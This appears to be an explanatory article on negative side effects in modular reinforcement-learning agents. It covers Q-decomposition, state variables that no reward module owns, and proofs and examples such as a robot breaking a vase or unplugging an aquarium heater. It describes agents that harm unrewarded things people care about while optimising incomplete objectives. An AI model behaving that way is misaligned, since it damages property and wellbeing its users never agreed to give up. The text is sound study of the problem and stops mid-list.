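# Side effects on state variables that no reward module owns

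## What is a decomposed agent, and which variables does it leave without an owner?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Usually a single reward function covers the whole task. Some designers instead build a decomposed, or modular, agent, in which each module has its own reward for one part of the task and a component called the arbitrator combines the modules' preferences into one action. The modules' rewards depend on only a few features of the world, and a home or a factory has many others. The agent can alter or break one of these without affecting any module's reward. Researchers have studied such side effects mainly in agents with a single reward function, so much of what can be said about them in decomposed agents follows from definitions or is extrapolated from that work,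 and little comes from direct experiment.

### States, rewards and action values

A state variable is one feature of the world, such as whether a door is open. The state is the values of all the variables together. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a numerical reward. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), describes the usual formal version, called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives these probabilities, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states.

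A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. To compare policies, we add up the rewards each would bring, usually multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Recursively, Q(s, a) equals the expected value of r + γ Q(s′, a′), where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state and a′ the next action. Once an agent has the action values of the best policy, it only has to pick the action with the highest value in each state.

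The agent has to learn these values, and in the simplest case it keeps a table with one row per state. Each experience moves one entry toward r + γ Q(s′, a′). The table's size is a problem because each variable the designer adds multiplies the number of states.

### Why designers divide the task

*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses a toy world in which a bunny on a five-by-five grid looks for food and avoids a wolf. The bunny's position alone gives 25 states. Adding the wolf's position gives 25 × 25 = 625, and adding the food's position gives 15,625. Splitting the task between two modules leaves each with a table of 625 states. FindFood tracks the bunny and the food, and AvoidWolf tracks the bunny and the wolf. FindFood receives a reward of 1.0 when the bunny eats and −0.1 for every step without food. AvoidWolf receives −1.0 when the wolf catches the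 bunny and 0.1 for every other step.

The reduced set of variables that a module observes is its state abstraction. In larger worlds, this leaves the module with far fewer states to consider. The maze game Pac-Boy, used in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), has 76 positions, 75 possible fruits and two ghosts, which give about 10²⁸ joint states. A module responsible for one fruit needs only the player's position and whether that fruit is still there, which give 152 combinations.

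### How Q-decomposition works

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposed the best-known method for recombining the modules. One round of it works as follows.

1. The world is in state s. Each module i reduces it to its own abstraction sᵢ.
2. Each module looks up its action values Qᵢ(sᵢ, a) for every action a open to the agent, and passes them to the arbitrator.
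3. The arbitrator adds them up, Q(s, a) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(sᵢ, a), and takes the action with the largest sum.
4. The world changes. Each module receives its own reward rᵢ, along with the information which action the agent took, and updates its own table.

Sprague and Ballard published GM-Sarsa in the same year ("GM" stands for "greatest mass", meaning the largest sum). They model the sub-goals as separate decision processes that must share actions, and look for policies that are good in the context of the whole task instead of solving each sub-goal alone and merging the answers. Simpkins and Isbell treat GM-Sarsa and the previous method as equivalent.

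Because the modules pass on values for all actions, not just their top choice, the agent can choose an action that no module ranks first. Suppose there is food to the east and a wolf not far behind it. FindFood puts east at 0.8, north at 0.6, south at 0.3 and west at 0.1. AvoidWolf puts east at −0.9, north at 0.3, south at 0.2 and west at 0.5. If each module passed on only its top action, the choice would be between east and west. Adding the values gives −0.1 for east, 0.9 for north, 0.5 for south and 0.6 for west, so the bunny goes north.

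### When the sum gives the best policy

The modules can update their tables in more than one way, and a good deal hangs on the choice. Under an algorithm called Sarsa, module i moves its entry for the last action toward

rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(sᵢ′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the arbitrator really takes next. Under Q-learning, the module moves the entry toward

rᵢ + γ maxᵦ Qᵢ(sᵢ′, b),

where b ranges over all actions, so the module counts on whichever next action would suit its own reward best. Sarsa is "on-policy", since it evaluates the policy that the agent is following; Q-learning is "off-policy". An undivided agent can safely use Q-learning, because it is free to take the action it counted on. A module in a decomposed agent is not, because the arbitrator may well take another. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which extends the method to goals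 with strict priorities, uses Russell and Zimdars's phrase for the mistake, the "illusion of control".

According to Russell and Zimdars, modules that run Sarsa produce a globally optimal policy, and modules that run Q-learning locally produce a suboptimal one. The difference comes from their update targets. Summed over all modules, the Sarsa targets give r + γ Q(s′, a′), where r is the overall reward and Q(s′, a′) is the sum of the modules' next values. A single undivided learner would use the same target. The Q-learning targets instead sum to r plus γ times the sum of the modules' separate maxima. That sum equals the maximum of the summed values when the modules share a best action in s′, and exceeds it when they don't. Local Q-learning therefore overrates the states in which the modules have no best action in common.

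Laroche and colleagues give a small example of how this can fail. An agent can stay where it is, achieve goal 1 for a reward r₁, or achieve goal 2 for a reward r₂, and achieving either goal ends the episode. Module 1's value for staying is γr₁, which is correct only if the agent goes for goal 1 on the next step. Module 2's value is γr₂, which likewise depends on the agent going for goal 2. With both rewards at 1 and γ at 0.9, staying has a summed value of 1.8 and each goal has a value of 1, so the agent stays put forever and collects nothing. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues report a similar failure in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, on a grid with gold and a treasure chest. Their agent with local Q-learning stood directly below the treasure and drove into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and the gold module's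 values still included gold to be collected later.

The problem is the local maximum, not off-policy learning itself. Juozapaitis and colleagues also tested a variant in which every module evaluates the action with the highest *summed* value. They proved that, in the table-based case, this variant converges to the optimal policy and to the correct values for each module.

The good result comes with conditions, which Laroche and colleagues spell out for an idealised version in which each module evaluates the arbitrator's current best policy:

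- The overall reward has to be the sum, or a weighted sum, of the module rewards.
- The modules have to use the same discount factor.
- Every module has to observe the full state.

Sarsa proper also requires exploration to fade out, because as long as the agent takes random actions to explore, the tables describe that exploring policy and not the best one.

Requiring a full state defeats the purpose of having modules, which was to work with a smaller state. FindFood does not observe the wolf. When the arbitrator turns the bunny away from a meal because the wolf is near, FindFood has no variable to explain the turn, so it learns one average value for very different situations. Laroche and colleagues say that convergence is not guaranteed when modules have reduced states. They also write that Russell and Zimdars did not allow modules to train on a local state. This is hard to reconcile with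 Russell and Zimdars's abstract, which lists much reduced state and action spaces for the modules as a benefit "in some cases". The two statements can both be true if the reduction loses nothing in those cases, but it isn't clear that the bunny's world is one of them. In practice the loss may be small. In Pac-Boy, modules with reduced states learned a near-optimal policy after ten rounds of training, and Laroche and colleagues never saw their method fail to converge.

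When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied AvoidWolf's reward by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written that module, the agent settled at a lower score. (Their remedy, Arbi-Q, gives the arbitrator a separate reward.) "Globally optimal" thus means optimal for the sum of the module rewards, at whatever scale the designers wrote them. If none of those rewards depends on a feature of the world, that feature does not enter the sum at any scale.

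### Scope, influence and ownership

The following terms specify exactly which features these are. They are not standard in the literature, but their definitions use only the reward and transition functions above.

The scope of a reward module is the set of state variables that its reward directly depends on. FindFood's scope contains the positions of the bunny and the food. Its scope is the same as its state abstraction, but the two can differ, because a module may have to observe variables that its reward doesn't directly depend on. For example, a module rewarded for delivering parcels may need to observe the traffic.

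*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) divides a robot's observations among several learners but gives them all the same reward, so every learner has the same scope. Its simulated robots collect items and have to avoid each other, and the method is meant for hardware that can have as little as 2 kilobytes of memory. A robot that records whether there is a neighbour in each of the 24 cells around it faces 2 to the power 24 states, close to 17 million. With a separate learner for each cell, the total is 48. In the experiments, every robot had eight sensors, each with its own learner, and a fixed procedure fused the learners' recommendations into a movement. The swarm did about as well as one that learned on the full state. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025), a benchmark for industrial control, has the reverse arrangement. One agent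 is rewarded for pure material in the containers of a sorting line and another for the throughput and efficiency of the press, but no arbitrator adds up their values.

A variable can matter to the agent as a means, so scope alone does not settle which variables count. To identify variables that matter in this way, one needs the influence graph, which has a node for every state variable and an arrow from X to Y if, under some action, a different present value of X, with everything else the same, would change the probabilities of Y's next value. (This assumes that, given the present state and the action, the variables take their next values independently of each other. Otherwise one has to look at their joint probabilities.) Because the definition holds the action fixed, the arrows show how the world works and leave out effects that occur only because the agent's policy reacts to X.

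Every state variable then falls into one of three classes:

- An *in-scope* variable belongs to the scope of at least one module.
- An *influencing* variable is outside every scope, but a path of arrows leads from it to an in-scope variable.
- An *unowned* variable is outside every scope, and no such path starts from it.

Arrows may run from in-scope or influencing variables to unowned ones, but not the other way, because any variable with an arrow to an in-scope or influencing variable is by definition an influencing variable.

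Each of the bunny's three variables is in some module's scope. If we add flowers to one cell of the grid, which can be standing or trampled but neither feed the bunny nor slow anyone down, the number of joint states doubles to 31,250. Each of the two modules still has only 625 states because the flowers are irrelevant to both modules' tasks, so the flowers are unowned.

### A household robot

A robot might have three modules. The cleaning module's reward depends on the dirt on the kitchen floor, the delivery module's on whether a cup has reached the table, and the charging module's on the battery. The room also has an aquarium, and its heater is plugged into the only socket that fits the robot's charger.

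| State variable | In the scope of | Path to an in-scope variable | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the kitchen floor | Cleaning | – | In-scope |
| Position of the cup | Delivery | – | In-scope |
| Battery charge | Charging | – | In-scope |
| Position of the robot | No module | Decides what the robot can clean, carry or plug into | Influencing |
| Kitchen door, open or shut | No module | Through the position of the robot | Influencing |
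| Aquarium heater, plugged in or not | No module | Blocks or frees the socket, and so affects the battery | Influencing |
| Fish, alive or dead | No module | None | Unowned |
| Order of the papers on the desk | No module | None | Unowned |

The heater matters to the agent only as a means, and in the wrong direction, because the battery charges sooner with the heater unplugged. A variable can influence something in scope without the agent's values favouring the setting that the residents want. The arrow from the heater to the fish does not change the fish's class, because only arrows that lead toward a scope can do that.

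The table depends on how the designer models the room. Under the strict definition, any influence counts as an arrow, however weak. For example, a dead fish might upset a resident, who then walks in with muddy shoes, so there is a path from the fish to the dirt on the floor. Few variables in a real house would then be unowned. Ownership is best understood as a property of a model, defined by the designer's chosen variables and arrows. A very weak path in that model will normally make very little difference to any module's action values.

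A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not call for, and it is negative if people would object to it. Moving the cup to the table is not a side effect, because the task called for it. Side effects can occur on both influencing and unowned variables. Unplugging the heater is a side effect on an influencing variable, and the death of the fish is one on an unowned variable. If the robot brushes past the desk and shifts a few papers that their owner was about to throw away, that is also a side effect, but not a negative one.

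A change is irreversible if no sequence of actions can restore the earlier value. The robot can plug the heater back in, but it cannot bring back the fish. Reordering the papers is reversible by this definition because some series of moves would restore the old order, even if the robot has no record of that order and would never find it. Whether a change is irreversible also depends on whose actions count, since a carpenter could repair a scratch in the table top that the robot could not.

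## Why does the agent treat damage to an unowned variable as free?

A Q-decomposition agent chooses between actions only by comparing sums of the modules' action values, so damage to a variable can count against an action only if it lowers some module's value for that action. Damage to an unowned variable never lowers any module's value, which follows from the definitions of scope and influence.

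### The proof

Split the state into two parts, (x, y), where y contains the unowned variables and x contains all the others, in-scope and influencing alike. The definitions give two facts:

- Every module's reward depends only on x and the action, so we can write it as rᵢ(x, a).
- The next value of x does not depend on y, so P(x′ | x, y, a) = P(x′ | x, a).

The next value of y may depend on anything, including where the robot is and what it does, because otherwise the robot could not break a vase.

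Let Qᵢⁿ be module i's action values with n steps left (the superscript is not a power). The proof is by induction on n.

1. With one step left, only the immediate reward counts, so Qᵢ¹(x, y, a) = rᵢ(x, a). This does not contain y.
2. Suppose that with n steps left no module's values depend on y. Then their sum does not depend on y either. As long as the arbitrator always breaks ties in the same way, it picks an action a*(x′) that depends only on x′.
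3. With n + 1 steps left, the value is Qᵢⁿ⁺¹(x, y, a) = rᵢ(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, a) Qᵢⁿ(x′, a*(x′)), where the sum runs over all possible x′. Nothing on the right-hand side contains y, so the values with n + 1 steps left do not depend on y.

The result therefore holds for any number of steps. It also holds for a task with no fixed end, because a γ below 1 makes very distant rewards negligible.

Two states that differ only in whether a vase is whole therefore have the same action values in every module, so the sums of those values are also the same. The agent takes the action with the highest sum, however small the margin and whatever the action does to the vase.

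To save memory, Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, proved a closely related result for agents that split a task into a hierarchy of subtasks. In his example, a taxi has to fetch and deliver a passenger, and the subtask of driving to a given place doesn't depend on the passenger's location or destination. Dropping both variables cuts the number of values stored for this subtask from 8,000 to 400. The property that makes this saving possible also leaves the vase out of the tables of stored values.

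Dietterich's condition is stricter than the one used here, since he also requires the irrelevant variables to change independently of the relevant ones. A vase fails that test, because whether it breaks depends on where the robot goes. The induction doesn't need this requirement, because a module's expected value sums over every possible outcome for y, and the probabilities of those outcomes sum to 1 whatever x is. Dietterich also gives a warning about exploration. If the agent explores by counting its visits to each full state, it may behave differently around a broken vase than around a whole one, and the values it learns can differ too. That difference would be an accident of exploration and could favour either state.

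A designer can find a model's unowned variables by working backwards from the reward and ruling out every variable that influences it. *Dynamic probabilistic logic models for effective abstractions in RL* (2021) describes how to collect the variables that directly influence the reward, then the variables that influence those, and so on. In a decomposed agent, the designer does this for each module and pools the results. The later rounds are needed because the agent maximises reward over many steps, as *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) points out.

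Leaving variables out is often safe. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) deals with variables that no action can change, such as the weather for a delivery robot. If the reward is the sum of one part that depends only on these variables and another part for the rest, a policy that is optimal for the second part is optimal overall. The agent loses nothing by ignoring the first part because its actions can't affect it. The agent can change unowned variables, but they don't affect its reward, so it still loses nothing by ignoring them, even though it may break a resident's vase.

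### The vase

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A robot has to deliver a parcel. Its delivery module gives 10 for arrival, and its energy module subtracts 1 per step. The short route takes 4 steps and knocks over a vase, and the long route takes 6 steps and touches nothing. There is no discounting.

| Route | Delivery module | Energy module | Sum | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
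| Short, 4 steps | 10 | −4 | 6 | Broken |
| Long, 6 steps | 10 | −6 | 4 | Whole |

The arbitrator takes the short route and the vase breaks. The same would happen if the detour lowered the sum by 0.01 instead of 2, because the short route's sum of 6 would still be higher than the detour's 5.99.

Rescaling the modules does not help. Multiplying the delivery reward by 100 adds the same amount to both routes, and shrinking the energy penalty narrows the gap between them without closing it. Even removing the energy module may not be enough. If the delivery module discounts with γ = 0.9, an arrival four steps away is worth about 6.6 and one six steps away about 5.3, so the short route still scores higher.

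Letting the modules observe the vase does not help either. A module with the vase in its state abstraction would have separate rows for "whole" and "broken", and with enough training it would fill them with the same numbers. More generally, an agent may observe a side effect without knowing that it is undesirable, as when a robot sees the scratch it has made on a wall (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*).

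A vase module that subtracts p for breaking the vase reduces the short route's sum to 6 − p, so the robot takes the long route once p is above 2. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which uses a robot that moves a box past a vase, gives the same remedy for someone who is worried about the vase in advance. But a large environment contains many other things, and the paper warns that an agent whose objective covers only one aspect might cause major disruption to the rest for "even a tiny advantage". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds, includes one modelled on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban in which the reward covers only reaching the goal.

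The designers may not notice the problem from the rewards, because the delivery module received its full 10 and the energy module got its best possible score. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that side effects are typically hard to identify at design time when they don't interfere with the task. In one of their examples, which has the same structure as the vase, it is optimal for a self-driving car that minimises travel time to drive fast through puddles, which splashes pedestrians.

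### From indifference to harm

The robot broke the vase because the vase was in the way. If the vase had been on the long route, the robot would have left it alone. So if the robot is merely indifferent to the vase, we should expect any damage to be accidental. Accidents could sometimes improve things, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives a reason to expect them to make things worse on average, which is that the environment may already reflect what people want. Someone put the vase upright on purpose, and most ways of disturbing it would make things worse.

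There is a stronger reason when variables compete for a resource. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the Q-decomposition paper, described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Edge.org. He wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the solution may be very bad.

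The indifference proof does not predict this damage, since an indifferent agent has no reason to push any variable to an extreme. The damage also depends on influencing variables, such as whether an aquarium heater occupies the socket that the robot's charger needs. Because the two compete for the socket, the charging module's values favour unplugging the heater. The agent is indifferent to the fish, so no module's values count the harm to them against unplugging it.

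*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this intuition mathematically. The world has L attributes, and a human wants more of each. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible, and C rises with every attribute, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The human gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and the robot changes the world continuously until the proxy is as high as it can go.

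Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system gives up diversity and well-being for more revenue and engagement. The designer's best state has all four attributes at 5, for a total utility of 20. The proxy's best state has revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

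Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises the end point: if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the room this frees to raise a listed attribute, and score higher on the proxy, so the state would not be final.

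This need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which it becomes one. For any level of utility u, however low, optimising any such proxy will eventually bring utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds if and only if, for every u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, the condition means that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

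The proof of the "if" direction extends the earlier argument. Compactness guarantees that one of the possible states with utility of at least u has the highest proxy score among them. If an omitted attribute can go lower in that state, the robot can trade it for more of a listed attribute and get a higher score. The new state scores higher than every state with utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u. As the robot pushes the proxy toward its maximum, it eventually reaches only states with utility below u.

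Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give three conditions that together are sufficient for the set to be compact, and the Alignment Newsletter restates them in plainer terms. First, each further unit of an attribute brings less utility per unit of resource, and this return shrinks toward zero. Second, the utility an attribute adds and the resource it uses do not depend on the levels of the other attributes. Third, an extra unit always uses at least some fixed amount of the resource. In the newsletter, Rohin Shah connects the result to Russell's remark that the system extracts whatever resources an omitted attribute was using and applies them elsewhere.

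### Do the conditions hold for a household robot?

The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a single proxy, and they do not train a reinforcement-learning agent. The model still partly applies to a decomposed agent, because the sum of its module rewards acts as a single proxy that depends on the variables in all the scopes. But several of the model's assumptions fit a small modular agent badly.

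The model differs most clearly from the house in how variables compete for resources. In the model, lowering any omitted attribute frees room for a listed one. In the house, unplugging the heater frees a socket, but shuffling the papers on the desk frees nothing. The theorem therefore applies to influencing variables such as the heater and to whatever depends on them, such as the fish. It gives no reason to expect an extreme value for an unowned variable that doesn't depend on a contested resource. The risk to such a variable is that, like the vase, it may be in the agent's way.

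The proxy also has to keep rising with every listed attribute, but many module rewards have a ceiling. Once the floor is clean, for example, more cleaning earns nothing. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises this objection to Russell's remark. An AI that has to make as many widgets as possible would gain by taking over the whole industry, while one that has to make 15 only needs to run the factory efficiently and can leave other variables as they are.

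The same post argues that a modest target may not be enough. Suppose the reward is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected value is −var(v) − (E(v) − 15)², so the AI gains by making the output more certain as well as by getting the average right. In a world with random disturbances, spare capacity and control over its suppliers help it do this. A charging module whose reward peaks at a full battery might similarly favour keeping the heater unplugged all day, in case the robot needs the socket. A more capable system could remove many sources of uncertainty, but a robot that can only drive, carry and plug things in has few ways to do so.

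The lower bounds also limit the damage. Utility can fall to any level only if some omitted attribute can fall without end, or at least very far. In a model of the house, a vase can break only once and the fish can die only once, so the loss may be serious but it is limited.

Household trades also come in discrete steps. A plug is either in or out, whereas the proof of the first theorem exchanges a tiny loss for a tiny gain. Discrete steps can protect a variable if taking the smallest possible amount from it takes more effort than the gain is worth, but they can also make the exchange much worse for people. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the human switch the robot off, they consider a worst case in which the robot destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a minute gain in a listed one. The best the human can then guarantee is to switch the robot off at once and gain nothing.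 To get a better result, they assume an *efficient* robot, which never makes a larger change than its proxy gain requires. Even an efficient robot would break the vase to avoid a detour of 0.01, because no other route earns the full 6.

If something unlisted holds a resource that a module can use, a small modular agent will tend to take it until the module has nothing more to gain or the drawbacks of taking it become too great. This is a weaker prediction than unlimited harm, which does not follow for such an agent.

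### Why a module written later comes too late

The indifference proof applies to both reversible and irreversible changes, because if no value depends on y, none depends on whether y can return to its earlier state. The agent is no more careful with the vase than with the papers. It will not put the papers back either, because each step of tidying uses energy and brings no reward. Whether a change is reversible does matter to the people who might want to correct the agent afterwards.

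Modular agents look easy to correct because a designer who finds a gap could fill it with another module. Simpkins and Isbell want programmers to be able to combine separately written modules without modifying them. Adding a module works for some gaps. A heater module that rewards every step in which the heater is plugged in gives a higher value to plugging it back in, and the robot does so if that reward outweighs the slower charging. The fish are unharmed if the designer writes the module within an hour and they can tolerate cold water for that long.

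Now suppose that the vase is already broken and the designer adds a module that gives a penalty of 1 for every step in which the vase is broken. No sequence of actions can repair it, so the module receives −1 at every step under every policy. With γ = 0.9, its value for every action is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. The arbitrator adds −10 to every sum, so the order of the actions stays the same and the robot behaves as before. A larger penalty would only lower all the sums further. The module can still protect the next vase, and a different module could reward the robot for fetching a replacement.

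Correcting an agent after a side effect appears is enough in some cases but not in others. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road, because their developers had programmed them not to run into obstacles. The developers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle the birds, which solved the problem. This late correction was good enough because the cars had lost only time. The same article gives a broken vase as an example of damage that is irreversible regardless of the agent's skills.

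*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that side effects are harmful because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. A module for arranging flowers is of little use if the agent has already broken every vase. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) argues that if the agent avoids side effects that reduce what it could achieve under the true reward, designers can correct a mistaken reward later and still get a good result. For irreversible changes, the protection has to be in place before the designers know which module is missing. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it infeasible to anticipate every negative side effect at design time, so designers will often learn that the vase needed a module only after it has broken.

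## Does splitting the reward create gaps that a single reward would not have?

When the robot breaks the vase, splitting the reward is the cause only if the overall reward, which the whole agent is supposed to maximise, covered the damage and the modules failed to account for it. If the overall reward never covered the vase, an undivided agent would break it too. The modules can fail to account for the damage because the penalty depends on a combination of variables that no module's reward covers, or because a module does not observe a variable that affects its own later reward.

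### The overall reward never covered the variable

The proof that damage to an unowned variable carries no penalty holds for any number of modules, including one. An undivided learner with the same parcel and energy rewards is a single module with a wider scope. The vase is still outside that scope, so this learner also takes the short route.

For any given policy, the split reward and the single reward give identical action values. If the overall reward is R = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, with weights wᵢ, then Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a). *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves this using only the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Merging the modules into one reward therefore doesn't make the action values depend on the vase. The equality fails when modules run local Q-learning, because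 each module then evaluates a different policy, but their values still don't depend on the vase.

Designers might still forget more variables when they write rewards module by module, since each can assume that someone else has covered the vase. Experiments on agents with a given set of rewards cannot show whether this happens, because it depends on how people write the rewards.

### The split loses a penalty for a combination

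Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot earns 2 for mopping the hall and 2 for admitting a visitor. A wet floor with a visitor on it is worth -5, because the visitor may slip. The floor takes an hour to dry, and the visitor won't wait that long.

| What the robot does | Mopping module | Door module | Sum of modules | Overall reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mops only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
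| Admits the visitor only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 | −1 |

An undivided learner with the overall reward does one of the two chores and gets a reward of 2. The decomposed agent does both, because its modules' rewards add up to 4. Once the floor is wet, the door module still assigns a value of 2 to opening the door, and no other module gives that action a negative value.

The floor is in the mopping module's scope and the visitor is in the door module's, but no module's reward depends on both. No choice of numbers for these two modules can reproduce the overall reward. The overall reward for doing both chores, minus the rewards for doing each chore alone, plus the reward for doing neither, is −1 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −5. The same calculation gives zero for any sum of one function of the floor and one function of the visitor, because every term is added once and subtracted once. The designers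 could prevent the accident by making mopping worth −1, but then the robot would never mop, even on days without visitors.

Changing the arbitrator does not help either. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents that have to avoid several moving objects and compute a separate value for each. Their arbitrator either adds the values or takes the smallest. If the robot's arbitrator takes the smallest value, doing both chores scores 2 and doing only one scores 0, so the robot still does both.

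The optimality result for Sarsa modules doesn't cover this robot, because its overall reward is not the sum of the module rewards. *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators* (2023) explicitly adopts that additive assumption from Russell and Zimdars. But addition alone is not the problem. As MacGlashan and colleagues point out, each component of a sum can be a non-linear function of the state variables. A third component with both the floor and the visitor in its scope could therefore hold the −5, which is one way to repair the split. The algorithm in *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leaves no room for this, because it requires each reward component to depend on a single state component. Narrow scopes save memory, but they also leave more combinations without an owner. (The same accident could happen with two separate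 robots, one with a mop and one at the door.)

A small measured loss from training on separate components would not rule out a gap of this kind. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, has a theorem that bounds the loss from optimising reward components separately. The bound is smaller when the components vary independently. But the theorem defines the overall reward as a weighted sum of the components, so the bound does not cover a penalty that none of them contains.

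### A module ignores a variable that it needs

Even if the module rewards add up correctly, a module can still go wrong by observing too little. Suppose the household robot could reach more dirt by pushing the kitchen door shut, which is worth 1 to the cleaning module. The robot can't open the door again, so shutting it would block a delivery worth 10. A delivery module that observes the door gives shutting it a value 10 lower than leaving it open, so the robot leaves it open. This also suits the residents, who want it open for the cat.

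Now the designers remove the door from the delivery module's state abstraction to save memory. Both actions leave the robot and the cup where they were, so the module looks up the same row of its table after either one. With Sarsa's one-step updates, it learns the same value for both. The cleaning module's 1 then determines the choice, and the robot shuts the door. (If the delivery module learned from the total reward of whole episodes, its values would still reflect the lost delivery.) The residents were protected before only because the robot happened to need the door open as well.

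Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* gives five conditions under which a subtask can safely ignore a state variable. His subtasks call one another like subroutines, while reward modules run side by side, but in both cases the designer has to decide what each one needs to observe.

- *Irrelevance to a subtask.* The ignored variables and the remaining ones change independently of each other, and no reward within the subtask depends on the ignored ones.
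- *Irrelevance to a basic action.* The expected immediate reward of the action is the same whatever the value of the ignored variable. In the taxi world every move costs 1, so one stored number per direction is enough.
- *Irrelevance to the result.* The ignored variable does not affect the state in which the subtask ends. Wherever the taxi starts, it ends up at the passenger's location once it has fetched the passenger. This condition usually fails with discounting, because a longer drive delays all later rewards.
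- *Termination.* Completing the subtask always completes the task above it, so there is no remaining reward to estimate.
- *Shielding.* The subtask can't run in the state in question, because a task above it has already ended.

Together, these conditions reduce the taxi's tables from 14,000 values to 632. An undivided learner needs 3,000. To test the first condition, a designer can check, for each basic action, whether the ignored variable affects the action's reward or its effect on the other variables. The designer also has to check that no subtask's own reward or stopping rule depends on the ignored variable.

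Dietterich's example of a violation is a taxi with a fuel tank. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and running out before the passenger arrives brings −20 and ends the trial. If fuel is left out of the subtask of driving to a given place, which seems natural because the best route doesn't depend on it, the subtask has no variable that predicts when the same move from the same square will bring −20. If, for illustration, one in ten moves from a certain square emptied the tank, the immediate reward in the table would be −1 − 0.1 × 20 = −3. That is too low for a taxi with a full tank and much too high for one on its last unit, whose correct reward is −21.

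Dietterich's remedy is to assign the −20 reward to the top-level task, which observes the fuel and decides when to refuel, and only the −1 per move to the driving subtask. He expects designers to find such assignments easy in most domains, but the programmer has to make them by hand.

MAXQ optimises each subtask without counting rewards that arrive after the subtask ends. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, compared this approach with learners that also count later rewards, in a six-by-six taxi world with two passengers. The learner that ignored later rewards settled on a slightly worse policy because it was too willing to take generous passengers to remote places.

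A subroutine that counts all later rewards might have to observe nearly every variable, so Marthi and colleagues looked for variables that it can still ignore. They start from the fact that if Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s), the second term is the same for every action and cannot change which action is best. For example, the stock market may affect the wealth of a taxi driver who owns shares, but it shouldn't affect which way the driver turns.

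A variable is *decoupled* from a subroutine if no choice within the subroutine changes the probabilities of the variable's value at the end. The subroutine can ignore a decoupled variable if the later reward also splits into two parts, one that depends only on decoupled variables and one that doesn't depend on the ignored variable. For example, suppose traffic changes each time a taxi has served a passenger, and heavy traffic brings a toll. The choice of passenger affects neither the traffic nor the toll, so the taxi can ignore both when choosing.

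Two small changes to the example show how this can fail. If traffic changes at every time step, the traffic at the end of a trip depends on the trip's length, and so on the choice of passenger. If some squares are cliffs that end the episode, the later reward can no longer be split. A taxi that falls loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards, so the risk of a mountain trip has to be weighed against that loss. The general rule, as Marthi and colleagues summarize it, is to keep only the variables that both matter to the calling routine and are affected by the subroutine.

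By this rule, the delivery module has to observe the kitchen door, since later deliveries depend on it and the robot can shut it. The rule does not require any module to observe the vase, because no later reward depends on it, even though the robot can break it. An abstraction is "safe" in this literature if it loses no reward, so a designer can follow all the conditions and still have a robot that breaks vases.

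### Checking scopes for gaps

Modules also have an advantage for safety, because their designers have to state what each reward depends on. They can put the state variables in the rows of a table and the modules in its columns, mark each module's scope and state abstraction, and check three things:

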